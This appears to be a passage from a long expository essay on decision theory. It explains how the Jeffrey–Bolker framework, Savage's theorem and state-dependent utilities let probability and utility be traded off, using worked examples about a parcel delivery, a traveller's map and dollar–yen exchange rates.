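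Broome similarly distinguishes decision from valuation. He argues that you ought to act nasty, but that it would be better for you if you acted nice. If you learned that you were going to act nice, you would have good reason to be pleased, because your twin would probably do the same. The utility of an event measures how good it is in this sense, which causal decision theory cannot represent.

Broome finds the same structure in monetary policy. A government can expand the money supply or leave it alone, and the public usually predicts which it will do. If people expect an expansion, expanding causes inflation and not expanding causes a depression. Whatever the public expects, the government does better by expanding. Still, it would be better if the government were going to leave the money supply alone, because the public would probably have expected that and there would be no inflation. An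 economist who wants to know which of these futures is better for the public can use the utilities of events, even if the government should not use them to choose its policy.

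## How much of a preference can be moved between probability and utility?

In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, two customers can rank every event in the same order even if one thinks a late parcel is fairly likely and would be a nuisance, while the other thinks it is unlikely but would be a disaster. Bolker's existence theorem guarantees that some probability P and value measure V fit a coherent ranking, but other pairs fit it equally well and can assign different probabilities to the same event.

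### Utility as a second probability

In 2009, the researcher Vladimir Nesov described a way of writing expected utility that makes probability and utility look alike. He assumed finitely many outcomes, each with a positive probability. He added a constant to the utilities to make them all positive, then divided them by the expected utility of the certain event, so that the certain event has an expected utility of one. Neither step changes the ranking of events.

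The parcel's utilities were 10, 6 and 0. Adding 5 makes them 15, 11 and 5, with an expected utility of 10. Dividing by 10 then gives the figures below.

| Event | P | Rescaled U | Q = P × U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| On time | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| Late | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Whole delivery | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Q is the value measure under a new name. On this scale it is never negative and totals one, so it obeys Kolmogorov's axioms just as P does. The utility of any event is the ratio of the two measures,

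U(A) = Q(A)/P(A),

and preference compares these ratios. "Early or on time" scores 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21, so it is better news than the certain event, which scores 1.

Q(A) is the share of the total expected value that comes from A. "Late" has 30% of the probability but only 15% of the value. That share means nothing by itself, because it depends on the constant we added. If we had added 15 instead of 5, "late" would have had 22.5% of the value, and the preferences would have been the same.

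The same rule also updates both measures on evidence. Suppose the customer learns that the parcel won't be late. The new P(early) is 0.2/0.7, about 0.286, and the new Q(early) is 0.3/0.85, about 0.353. The ratio of Q to P gives the new utility of early delivery, about 1.24, which is the old utility of 1.5 divided by 1.21, the utility of the news. Updating both measures therefore rescales the utilities so that the customer's new situation has utility 1, and doesn't otherwise change them.

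Although Q can vary so freely, choosing Q cannot make every P fit every ranking. Nesov showed this with an example of three outcomes. Suppose a, b and c are equally likely, and the agent prefers a to b and b to c. Then "a or c" has the average utility of a and c, and "b or c" has the average utility of b and c. The first average must be higher, so no choice of utilities lets this agent prefer "b or c" to "a or c".

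With other probabilities, the agent can prefer a to b and still prefer "b or c" to "a or c". Nesov gave a, b and c probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and values of Q of 1/4, 3/4 and 0, which makes "a or c" worth 1/2 and "b or c" worth 3/4. The averaging axiom rules out a probability of zero, but the same reversal can happen when all the probabilities are positive. If an early parcel has a probability of 0.1, an on-time one 0.6 and a late one 0.3, with utilities of 10, 6 and 0, then "early or late" is worth only 1/0.4 = 2.5, because it probably means late, while "on time or late" is worth 3.6/0.9 = 4.

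Nesov concluded that nobody can settle an agent's prior probabilities (those it holds before seeing evidence) without also settling what it values. His example supports a narrower claim. A ranking of events rules out some probabilities, but the example doesn't show how many remain possible.

### Events as arrows

The researcher Scott Garrabrant turned Nesov's observation into a picture, which Demski later wrote up. Each event A is an arrow from the origin to the point (P(A), V(A)). If we subtract 5 from the parcel's original utilities, so that the certain event is worth 0, the arrows end at (0.2, 1) for "early", (0.5, 0.5) for "on time" and (0.3, −1.5) for "late".

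The arrows add over disjoint events because P and V both do. Placing the tail of the "late" arrow at the tip of the "early" arrow gives the arrow for "early or late", which ends at (0.5, −0.5). All three arrows add up to (1, 0), the arrow for the certain event. An arrow's slope is V(A)/P(A), the utility of the event A, so a better event's arrow points further anticlockwise. The arrow's length doesn't affect the event's rank.

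Both of Bolker's distinctive axioms are easy to see here. Averaging holds because the sum of two arrows points between them. Impartiality concerns two equally good events, whose arrows lie along the same line. Adding a third arrow in another direction turns the shorter of the two more than the longer, so the two sums point in the same direction only if the original arrows had the same length. This is true whichever such third arrow we add.

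Now suppose that someone erases the axes but leaves the arrows. The order of their directions is still there, but "rightwards" and "upwards" are not, and several choices of axes will do. In terms of the original axes, three kinds of change preserve the order:

- Stretching the picture vertically multiplies every utility by a positive number.
- Moving each tip up in proportion to its P adds a constant to every utility.
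- Moving each tip sideways in proportion to its V changes the probabilities.

The first two are changes of unit and zero, which ordinary expected utility theory also allows. The third is specific to the Jeffrey–Bolker theory. Demski describes the new freedom as a rotation, which combines sideways and vertical changes. A mirror image is not allowed, because it would reverse the agent's preferences. Every arrow must also still point to the right of the vertical axis, because otherwise some possible event would have a probability of zero or less.

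### The uniqueness theorem

Bolker restated his theorem on uniqueness when he presented the theory to decision theorists in 1967. Take a complete, atomless Boolean algebra, a probability P with a signed measure V, and another such pair P′ and V′. As Broome sets out the theorem, the two pairs represent the same preferences if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

V′ = aV + bP and P′ = cV + dP,

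where

- ad − bc > 0,
- cV(T) + d = 1, and
- cV(A) + dP(A) > 0 for every event A except the impossible one.

The inequality ad − bc > 0 excludes mirror images. The other conditions make the new probabilities total one and keep them positive. Dividing V′ by P′, and then dividing top and bottom by P, gives the new utility:

U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d).

This is a fractional linear transformation. When c is zero, d must be one, and the formula reduces to aU + b with the probabilities unchanged. When c is not zero, the probabilities change, and so do the ratios between utility differences.

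Broome simplifies the conditions by giving the certain event a utility of 0 in both pairs. Then b = 0 and d = 1, so

V′ = aV, P′ = P + cV and U′ = aU/(1 + cU).

The number a only sets the unit of utility. So once the zero and unit are fixed, a single number c describes every way of moving a preference between probability and utility.

### A less likely but worse delay

If the certain event stays at 0, with a = 1 and c = 0.1, then V does not change and each probability changes by a tenth of V.

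| Event | P | V | U | P′ = P + 0.1V | U′ = V/P′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 0.30 | 3.33 |
| Early or on time | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.14 | 0.85 | 1.76 |
| On time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Whole delivery | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Early or late | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.45 | −1.11 |
| On time or late | 0.8 | −1 | −1.25 | 0.70 | −1.43 |
| Late | 0.3 | −1.5 | −5 | 0.15 | −10 |

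The seven events are in order of preference, and utility falls from top to bottom in both columns. "Late" is half as likely under P′ as under P, and twice as bad. The order of the probabilities also changes, since "late" is more likely than "early" under P but only half as likely as "early" under P′.

The new probabilities are the same as Nesov's Q because we found Q by adding 5 to the original utilities and dividing by 10, which is the same as adding 10 to the utilities in this table and dividing by 10. So Q = P(U + 10)/10 = P + 0.1V. Any Q that Nesov's method produces can serve as the probability in another description of the same preferences. The old probability then becomes part of the utility, since U′ = 10 − 10P/P′. For "late", this is 10 − 10 × 0.3/0.15 = −10.

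How far can this go? The formula P′(A) = P(A)[1 + cU(A)] shows that a positive c raises the probability of every event better than the certain one and lowers the probability of every event worse than it. A negative c does the opposite. With c = −0.1, for example, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and the utilities are 10, 1.11 and −3.33. The worst event has a utility of −5, so c must be below 0.2 for "late" to keep a positive probability. The best has a utility of 5, so c must be above −0.2 for "early" to keep one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general range, from −1 divided by the highest utility to −1 divided by the lowest. (Its formula also multiplies each utility by 1 + c, so its figures here would be 1.1 times as large.)

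Across this range, the probability of "late" can be anything between 0 and 0.6, that of "early" between 0 and 0.4, and that of "on time" between 0.4 and 0.6. The three can't vary separately. If an observer learns that the customer gives "early" a probability of 0.3, then c must be 0.1, which determines the other two probabilities.

Some judgements of probability don't change. Two equally good events have the same U, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If one is three times as likely as the other under P, it is also three times as likely under P′. For an event exactly as good as the certain one, the factor is 1, so its probability stays the same. Broome proves a related result about groups. If every individual's preferences and the social preferences are coherent, the social preferences satisfy the Pareto condition, and a weak independence assumption holds, then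 the individual and social probabilities must be equal for any event that every individual ranks equal to the certain one.

### Why three outcomes are not enough

The table illustrates the transformation, but its algebra isn't atomless, as the theorem requires, because "early", "on time" and "late" contain nothing narrower.

With so few events, the ranking is compatible with even more descriptions than the theorem allows. For example, keeping the original utilities of 10, 6 and 0 but changing the probabilities to 0.21, 0.50 and 0.29 raises the expected utility from 5 to 5.1 and leaves all seven events in the same order. No fractional linear transformation connects this description with the original one. It would have to leave the three utilities unchanged, and a fractional linear transformation that leaves three different numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged, so the probabilities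 would have to stay the same too.

The two descriptions give the same ranking of the seven coarse events but different rankings of some finer ones. For example, the customer might also consider a dial whose pointer is equally likely to stop anywhere, has no connection with the parcel, and doesn't matter to the customer. The customer can then rank news such as "the parcel is early, or it is late and the pointer stops in the first two-thirds of the dial". With the original probabilities, the "early" part has a V of 1 and two-thirds of "late" has a V of −1, so this news is as good as the certain event. With probabilities of 0.21, 0.50 and 0.29, the news would be as good as the certain event only if the pointer had to stop in about the first 0.70 of the dial.

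The dial doesn't distinguish P from P′, however. Under P′, the "early" part still has a V of 1 and two-thirds of "late" still has a V of −1. The probability of the news is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 under P and 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 under P′. The two must be equal because the news ranks equally with the certain event. Dividing events ever more finely rules out every alternative description except those in Bolker's theorem.

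### A road and an old map

Demski noticed that his rotation can make an agent's act look like evidence about something that was previously independent of the act. The following variation on his example shows that this affects which acts some decision theories recommend.

A traveller will take the high road or the low road and has an old map that may be inaccurate. If the map is accurate, the high road leads to a rich city. If not, the high road leads to bandits. The low road leads to a dull village in either case. The traveller gives all four combinations of road and map accuracy equal probability.

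| Road and map | P | U | V | P′ = P + 0.1V | U′ = V/P′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High road, map accurate | 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.500 | 5 |
| High road, map inaccurate | 0.25 | −8 | −2 | 0.050 | −40 |
| Low road, map accurate | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.225 | −1.11 |
| Low road, map inaccurate | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.225 | −1.11 |

Under P, the map has an even chance of being accurate whichever road the traveller takes. Under P′, the chance is 0.50/0.55, about 0.91, on the high road and still 0.50 on the low road, so taking the high road is evidence that the map is accurate. But the high road still ranks above the low road. The high road is worth 1 under the first description and about 0.91 under the second, while the low road is worth −1 under the first and about −1.11 under the second.

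A causal decision theorist gives both roads the same probability that the map is accurate, since the choice of road doesn't affect the map. Under P this probability is 0.5, and the high road is worth 1 and the low road −1, as before. Under P′ it is 0.500 + 0.225 = 0.725. The high road is then worth 0.725 × 5 + 0.275 × (−40), or about −7.4, and the low road −1.11, so the causal theorist now recommends the low road.

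So two descriptions of an agent's probabilities and utilities can produce the same ranking of events by news value and still imply opposite choices for a causal theorist. The choice between them, which Bolker's theorem leaves open, doesn't matter to someone who ranks acts by their news value. But someone who judges acts by their effects needs to know which probabilities are right, and the ranking of events does not determine that.

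### When the freedom disappears

All the utilities so far have had an upper and a lower limit. If the agent's utilities for events have neither, which requires infinitely many outcomes, then P is unique.

This is because every possible event must keep a positive probability, so 1 + cU must be positive for every utility U. If c is 0.001, any event with a utility below −1,000 violates this condition, and if c is −0.001, any event with a utility above 1,000 does. If c is closer to zero, it takes a more extreme event to violate the condition, but the agent always has one. Therefore c must be zero, so P cannot change and U can change only in its zero and unit. In the picture, some arrows point almost straight up and others almost straight down, so any sideways movement in proportion to V would push one of them past the vertical.

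Bolker describes this in terms of measures. The linear combinations of P and V form a plane, and any combination that is positive for every possible event is a candidate for the probability once it is rescaled. For the parcel, with the dial included, these candidates fill the wedge between P − 0.2V and P + 0.2V. When utility is unbounded above and below, the wedge shrinks to a single ray, the positive multiples of P.

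Utilities that are unbounded in only one direction don't have this effect. Suppose the certain event is worth 0, no event is worth less than −5, and there is no upper limit. Any c from 0 up to 0.2 is then allowed. With c = 0.1, utilities of 10, 90 and 990 become 5, 9 and 9.9, and no event reaches 10. The new description gives the best events lower utilities but higher probabilities. An event that was worth 990 is now a hundred times as likely.

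Broome points out that the reverse is also possible. If utilities approach an upper limit without reaching it, a suitable transformation removes the limit. So unbounded utility doesn't have to mean that anything is extremely desirable, since the same preferences may have another description in which nothing is worth more than 10. But no transformation can remove unboundedness in *both* directions, so it is a feature of the preferences themselves.

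But it is hard to say what that feature is. Preferences of this kind have no best or worst event, but neither do many bounded preferences. Jeffrey found a necessary and sufficient condition, which Broome calls "intuitively opaque". So it is hard to judge whether an ordinary person's preferences might determine P uniquely. It would also be odd to call someone irrational for having limits to how good or bad they find things.

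### Other ways to fix the probabilities

A less drastic solution is to add information about likelihood. The customer has said that an on-time parcel is better than the whole delivery, which is better than "early or late". If the customer also says that "on time" and "early or late" are equally likely, then 0.5 + 0.5c must equal 0.5 − 0.5c, so c is zero and only the original probabilities remain. One exact comparison between events with different values of V is always enough. If the customer says only that "late" is likelier than "early", then 0.3 − 1.5c must exceed 0.2 + c, so c must be below 0.04, which narrows its range but doesn't fix its value.

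The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two general results of this kind. Joyce added a second ranking, of events by how likely they are, with axioms for that ranking and axioms that connect it to preference. Bradley added conditional propositions to the algebra, such as "if it rains, the parcel is late", with axioms for how an agent ranks them. Either addition makes P unique and leaves only the zero and unit of utility to choose.

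According to Broome, Bolker and Jeffrey explained that Savage's theory and others like it get a unique probability from preferences alone because they use more preferences. For example, one bet might pay a prize if the parcel is early, and another might pay the same prize if it is late. If the prize is equally valuable in both cases, a customer with probabilities P prefers the bet on "late", and a customer with probabilities P′ prefers the bet on "early". Savage's theory includes both bets in the ranking and treats the prize as equally good in either state, so P and P′ no longer fit the same preferences.

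### Risk-neutral probabilities

Bets are plentiful in finance, but a dollar won is worth more to investors in a slump, when they have less to spend, than in a boom. Financial economists therefore often work with probabilities that differ from anyone's forecast.

Suppose an investor thinks a boom and a slump are equally likely, and an extra dollar is worth 1 unit of utility in a boom and 2 in a slump. With no interest, a promise to pay $1 in either case costs $1 today.

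| State | Probability | Utility of an extra dollar | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Slump | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 2/3 |

The promise is worth 1.5 units, and the slump accounts for two-thirds of that. So, for small amounts, the investor will pay up to two-thirds of a dollar for $1 in a slump and up to one-third of a dollar for $1 in a boom. These prices are positive and add up to one. They are called risk-neutral probabilities because someone who cared only about average winnings and thought a slump twice as likely as a boom would pay the same prices.

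Suppose a share pays $120 in a boom and $60 in a slump. The investor expects it to pay $90 on average. Its price at these rates is (1/3) × 120 + (2/3) × 60 = $80. The investor says the price is $10 lower because the share pays less when money matters more. The risk-neutral trader says it is lower because a slump is likely. Both would trade at $80, so the price alone doesn't show which explanation is true.

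A trader can work out the risk-neutral probabilities without knowing anyone's beliefs. If the share costs $80, the risk-neutral probability q of a boom must satisfy 120q + 60(1 − q) = 80, so q is 1/3. The trader can then price a contract that pays $30 in a boom and nothing in a slump at (1/3) × 30 = $10. The trader can get the same payoffs for the same $10 by buying half a share for $40 and borrowing the other $30. After repaying the loan, the trader has 60 − 30 = $30 in a boom and 30 − 30 = $0 in a slump. If the contract had any other price, someone could make a riskless profit by trading it against the half share and the loan.

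As in the parcel example, different probabilities and utilities can have the same products. But the financial reweighting depends on how much an *extra dollar* is worth in each state, while Bolker's depends on how good the event is as a whole. The investor's reweighting raises the probability of the bad state, whereas Bolker's can raise the probability of good events or bad ones, depending on the sign of c. The risk-neutral probability is also unique for a different reason. With two states and two independent assets, the prices of the share and the loan fix it at 1/3, but they don't determine the investor's own probability. An investor who thought a slump had a probability of 0.8, and valued an extra dollar twice as much in a boom as in a slump, would pay the same prices.

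## Which part of a preference counts as belief, and which as desire?

Two investors can pay the same price for every asset and still disagree about how likely a slump is, if they also disagree about how much a dollar will be worth in one. Savage's theorem derives a single probability from an agent's preferences, but that probability is unique only on the assumption that a prize is worth the same to the agent in every state. The agent's choices can't show whether that assumption is true.

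### Dollars or yen

Suppose a trader knows that next year a dollar will buy either 300 yen ("strong") or 100 yen ("weak"). An observer watches the trader choose between small dollar prizes and concludes that the trader gives each state a probability of 0.5 and gets one unit of utility per dollar. A second observer changes the probabilities to 0.25 for strong and 0.75 for weak, doubles every utility in the strong state, and multiplies every utility in the weak state by 2/3.

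| Prospect | First observer's utilities (strong, weak) | Expected utility at 0.5, 0.5 | Second observer's utilities (strong, weak) | Expected utility at 0.25, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 if strong | 9, 0 | 4.5 | 18, 0 | 4.5 |
| $9 if weak | 0, 9 | 4.5 | 0, 6 | 4.5 |
| $6 either way | 6, 6 | 6 | 12, 4 | 6 |
| $3 if strong, $9 if weak | 3, 9 | 6 | 6, 6 | 6 |

Every expected utility stays the same, because 0.25 × 2 and 0.75 × 2/3 are both 0.5. No choice between prospects of this kind can show which observer is right.

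The second description is an ordinary one. Its utilities count yen, at 150 yen to the unit, and the prospect in the last row pays 900 yen in either state. The first observer describes someone who cares about dollars and thinks the two states equally likely. The second describes someone who will spend the winnings in Japan and thinks a weak dollar three times as likely as a strong one. For that person, $6 has a state-dependent utility of 12 in the strong state and 4 in the weak one. The probabilities an observer infers therefore depend on which currency the observer takes to have a constant value. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used currencies to make this point in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990).

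Both traders can satisfy Savage's axioms, which require them to rank prizes in the same order in every state. Each prefers more dollars to fewer whether the dollar is strong or weak. The claim that $6 is *equally* good in both states goes further than that. The economist Edi Karni calls it a convention that lacks any meaning in terms of choice. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, proves the point for any number of states. Pick a positive number γ(s) for each state s, within some upper limit, and let E(γ) be its average under the original probabilities. Then set

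P′(s) = P(s)γ(s)/E(γ) and U′(x, s) = U(x)/γ(s).

In each state, the new probability times the new utility equals the old product divided by E(γ). Since E(γ) is the same for every state, the ranking of acts doesn't change. For the trader, γ is 0.5 in the strong state and 1.5 in the weak one.

The choice of description can matter in practice when people can influence what happens. According to a result Karni mentions, an insurer may describe a client's present choices correctly but get the client's probabilities and utilities wrong, and so mispredict how the client will respond to new information. The insurer might then offer a revised policy that the client is willing to buy but that gives the client too little reason to take the precautions the insurer is counting on.

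### Why the freedom is wider than for events

In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, once the zero and unit of utility are fixed, the alternatives to a given probability and utility differ only in a single number, c. Karni's method has a separate number for each state, but only their ratios matter, so ten states leave nine free choices. Karni's method allows "strong" to have any probability between 0 and 1, whereas the probability of a late parcel could not go above 0.6 in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory. Bolker's transformation also preserves the relative probabilities of equally good events, which Karni's need not do.

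Savage's agent ranks only whole acts, each of which has a result in every state, so it never compares a result in one state with a result in another. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, "the dollar is strong and I get $6" and "the dollar is weak and I get $6" are both events, so the agent has to rank them. The trader who cares about dollars may be indifferent between them, while the one who cares about yen prefers the first, by 12 to 4. Bolker's transformation never changes the ranking of events, so it can't turn one trader's preferences into the other's.

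We can't tell from Savage's ranking of acts whether the agent welcomes a strong dollar for its own sake. If we add 100 to every utility in the state where the dollar is strong, the expected utility of every act rises by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change.

Savage's theory still yields a unique probability because the convention stipulates that $6 is equally good in both states. A Jeffrey–Bolker agent makes that comparison itself and may judge $6 to be equally good in both states or better in one.

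### Having probabilities and being describable by them

Even if prizes have the same value in every state, the probabilities in Savage's theorem may not be the agent's degrees of belief, as the earlier example of squared credences showed. The philosopher Lyle Zynda developed this objection in 2000, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*.

Zynda's example uses a scale of confidence from 1 to 10, where an event with probability P scores 9P + 1. A customer who gives "early" a probability of 0.2 and "late" a probability of 0.3 has confidence 2.8 in the first and 3.7 in the second. The customer's confidence in "early or late" is 5.5, although the two scores add up to 6.5. If the customer subtracts 1 from each score and divides by 9 before averaging utilities, the customer makes the same choices as an expected utility maximiser.

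Zynda concluded that an agent who can be described as having probabilities does not necessarily have them. Someone who uses these theorems to defend additive credences could treat talk of credence as just a convenient way to describe preferences. Otherwise they need a further reason, such as simplicity, to think the additive description is the true one.

A score of 5.5 on Zynda's scale may be only another way of writing 0.5, as 50 degrees Fahrenheit is another way of writing 10 degrees Celsius. In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, the philosopher Edward Elliott asks when two such descriptions express different psychological models and when they are notational variants. The case for a variant is strong in Zynda's example. The scores put events in the same order of likelihood as the probabilities do, and they obey a rule as strict as additivity, since the score for "A or B"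 is the sum of the two scores minus 1. The two traders are harder to reconcile, because one thinks the states equally likely and the other doesn't.

Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, support the objection with a story about Sherlock Holmes. Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now believes that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, which no longer match his actual credences and utilities.

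Meacham and Weisberg reject the reply that nobody could be in this state because beliefs and desires just are whatever makes sense of a person's preferences. They answer that this is an extra claim about psychology, and they find no good version of it. If the claim is that people's preferences satisfy the axioms, the Allais choices count against it, and so do more familiar habits. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. If the claim is that people satisfy the axioms approximately, rival theories predict their choices better. A third version is that the theorem would describe our credences correctly if our preferences did satisfy the axioms. There is no evidence for this, since nobody has studied such people. Some of them might have state-dependent utilities, which the theorem would misdescribe.

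One can also *define* degrees of belief as the numbers that the theorem assigns. Anyone who violates the axioms then has no degrees of belief, and Easwaran's complaint applies, since "maximise expected utility" is no longer advice to anyone.

These arguments are convincing against the idea that a theorem about preferences establishes what belief *is*, but they don't show that preferences are poor evidence of belief. A customer who pays a lot for a bet on "late" has probably revealed something about how likely they think a delay is, even if their other choices violate an axiom.

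The objection also affects arguments that use representation theorems to justify additive credences. These arguments infer "your credences ought to be additive" from "your preferences ought to satisfy the axioms", which requires that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms has additive credences. Holmes after the blow is a counterexample if his new credences are incoherent. Meacham and Weisberg favour defending the norms of decision theory as we defend moral principles, by weighing their advantages and disadvantages and checking them against considered judgements about cases.

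### Finding the probabilities another way

Several theorists have tried to recover a unique probability by asking the agent about more than ordinary acts. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler and colleagues (1983) add the preferences the agent would have under a hypothetical probability distribution. Suppose the trader imagines that "strong" and "weak" each have a probability of 0.5. The trader who cares about dollars is still indifferent between $9 if strong and $9 if weak. The one who cares about yen now values the first at 9 and the second at 3. Since that trader is indifferent between the two in reality, their actual probability for "strong" must be lower than 0.5, and the ratio of 9 to 3 shows that it is 0.25. The method assumes that the trader's tastes are the same in the imagined case as in the real one. It also relies on answers to hypothetical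 questions, which we cannot check against actual purchases.

Karni wants to identify an agent's probabilities from choices alone. His framework includes actions that affect what happens and information that arrives before the agent acts. For example, someone might have a cholesterol test, choose a diet in light of it, and hold an insurance policy that pays out after a heart attack. If the policy pays exactly enough to make a heart attack no worse than good health, the person has no stake in which of the two happens, so they judge the diet only by how much trouble it is, whatever the test shows. An observer can use this pattern of choice to identify a "constant utility bet" without assuming that the same payment is equally good with or without a heart attack. The person's choices among other bets then reveal their probabilities.

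The method requires that actions and test results not change how strongly the person prefers one payment to another given a heart attack. It also requires that, for each possible effect, some payment can make up for it. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his 1999 book, James Joyce objects to a similar requirement in a theory by Peter Fishburn. Joyce compares an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes with a thousand years of peace and prosperity. Fishburn's axioms imply that some act would make a person indifferent between the two, but there is no such act. The objection seems to apply to Karni's bets too, at least when one of the possible effects is death.

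Joyce's own remedy is to add a second ranking of events, by how likely the agent thinks they are. The preferences of the traveller with the old map fitted two sets of probabilities. Also judging that the map is as likely to be accurate as not on the high road would rule out the second set. The two rankings can't be completely independent, because preferences already determine the relative probabilities of equally good events, and the likelihood ranking has to agree with those probabilities.

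This approach assumes that comparisons of likelihood are facts about a person's mind that don't have to be derived from preferences. Joyce thinks it is "wrong-headed" to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire, because this makes the standards for belief depend too much on practical advantage and requires implausibly rich preferences. Karni, by contrast, treats choices as the only evidence that could refute a theory of choice. Someone who agrees with Karni will think that a theorist who adds Joyce's second ranking is simply assuming the answer.

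Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, keeps preference as the only basic ranking but extends it to conditional prospects such as "if the parcel is late, I get a refund". With the certain event at a utility of 0, his rule is

U(if A, then B) = P(A) × [U(A and B) − U(A)].

The bracket is the improvement B makes given A, and the agent weights it by the probability of A. The two earlier descriptions of the customer fitted the same ranking of events. In the first, "late" had a probability of 0.3 and a utility of −5, and in the second a probability of 0.15 and a utility of −10. If a late parcel with a refund is worth −2 under the first description and an early parcel with a free gift is worth 10, Bolker's transformation turns these values into −2.5 and 5.

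| Conditional prospect | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| If late, a refund | 0.3 × (−2 + 5) = 0.9 | 0.15 × (−2.5 + 10) = 1.125 |
| If early, a gift | 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 1.0 | 0.3 × (5 − 3.33) = 0.5 |

A customer who fits the first description would rather hear about the gift, and one who fits the second would rather hear about the refund, so the two descriptions no longer represent the same preferences. Bradley's rule evaluates each result together with the state in which it occurs, so he doesn't need Savage's convention to obtain a unique probability.

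Bradley's approach has the drawback of relying on a disputed theory of conditionals. He accepts Adams's thesis that a rational person's credence in "if A, then B" is the conditional probability of B given A. David Lewis and others proved that this can't hold in general if conditionals are ordinary propositions with ordinary probabilities. Bradley responds by giving conditionals a logic of their own, in which credences in them don't have to obey the usual axioms. His agents must also rank prospects like "if the coin lands heads, it will be fine tomorrow", which are close to the gambles that Jeffrey wanted to avoid.

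Evidence can also come from outside preference, most simply from asking the trader how likely a strong dollar is. But paying for accurate answers can distort them. Suppose a firm pays in dollars according to the Brier score. For the trader who cares about yen, a dollar is worth three times as much in the strong state, so the weight on that state is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, the same as the weight on the weak state. This trader does best by reporting 0.5 while believing 0.25, which hides the difference between the traders that a sincere report would reveal.

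Calibration is the match between a person's credences and how often the events happen. If a trader's answer in many similar cases is 0.25, and the dollar turns out strong in about a quarter of them, it is reasonable to think that 0.25 reflects a belief. But this test works only for people whose beliefs are fairly accurate. An overconfident person also has beliefs, and an observer who relied on calibration would replace them with more accurate ones. Surprise may be a more direct sign, since a trader who gives a strong dollar a probability of 0.25 should be more surprised by it than one who gives it 0.5. Meacham and Weisberg, citing the philosopher David Christensen, make the related point that beliefs are connected with fear, anger, perception and memory as well as with preference, and that there is no obvious reason to define them by just one of these.

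### Evidence first, or a measure of caring

In *Probability Theory* (2003), the physicist Edwin Jaynes derives the rules of probability from requirements on reasoning, none of which involve what anyone wants. He requires that degrees of plausibility be real numbers, that they change in sensible directions as evidence comes in, and that two valid ways of reaching a conclusion give it the same number. He introduces utilities later, when he considers choices about how to act.

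On this view, the trader's probabilities should depend on the evidence about exchange rates, not on whether the trader will spend the winnings in New York or Tokyo. The view also explains what is wrong with wishful thinking. Bolker's transformation with a positive c makes every event that is better than the certain event more probable, just because it is better. This is harmless when describing preferences, but it would be absurd to form beliefs this way.

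Jaynes's approach leaves two gaps. The evidence may be compatible with a range of probabilities, especially when there is little of it. Also, the original problem was how an observer could tell what the trader believes, and a theory of what the trader ought to believe doesn't solve it.

Demski draws a different lesson from the Jeffrey–Bolker theory. If probability and utility can be exchanged without changing any preference, he finds it somewhat more natural to see probability as a "caring measure", meaning how much an agent cares about what happens in each possible world. Nesov's version of expected utility fits this view, since it treats probability and value as two measures of the same kind. The trader's probability of 0.75 for a weak dollar would then mean that what happens in weak-dollar worlds counts three times as much in the trader's decisions as what happens in the others.

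People sometimes weight possibilities like this when they plan. A campaigner may plan mainly for a close election because her work would make a difference then, even if she doesn't think a close election is likely. The caring view can also explain ordinary learning. When an agent learns that some worlds aren't actual, it drops them without changing how much it cares about the remaining worlds relative to one another.

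The caring view has more trouble explaining error. If 0.75 only measures caring, a trader who assigns 0.75 to a weak dollar every year has made no mistake, even if the dollar is nearly always strong. The view also gives no reason to expect a sensible person's weights to match observed frequencies. The campaigner can distinguish the possibility she is planning for from the one she expects, but the caring view gives her only one number for both. The exchange between probability and utility is good evidence that preferences over events don't reveal the boundary between belief and desire, but weaker evidence that no boundary exists.

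Even so, we can't separate belief from desire by sorting the things people have preferences about into those that involve belief and those that don't. Broome discusses an attempt to do this for social decisions. Some economists think a society should respect people's preferences about final outcomes but not their preferences about uncertain prospects, because the latter depend on beliefs that may be mistaken. They argue that democracy requires respect for what people want, not for their estimates of probability. Suppose a town's residents all want a flood barrier, but only because they greatly overestimate the risk of floods. These economists would ignore the residents' preference for the barrier but respect their preference for dry houses.

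Broome objects that preferences about outcomes depend on beliefs too. People want a dry house partly because of what they think will probably follow from having one. He allows that complete possible worlds might be an exception, but Bolker's algebra contains no events that specific. A practical distinction between outcomes and prospects is often good enough for a particular decision, but it is much harder to defend as a division between pure wants and wants mixed with belief.

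### What learning changes

A change of mind about facts can look like a change of taste. In the delivery example, the customer's utilities for "early", "on time" and "late" were 10, 6 and 0, and the delivery was worth 5. Suppose the customer learns that the parcel won't be early. The probability of "on time" rises to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and that of "late" to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so the delivery is now worth

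0.625 × 6 + 0.375 × 0 = 3.75.

The customer likes the delivery less but hasn't changed their mind about how good it is for a parcel to be on time or late. If these are the most specific outcomes, their utilities stay fixed and only their probabilities change.

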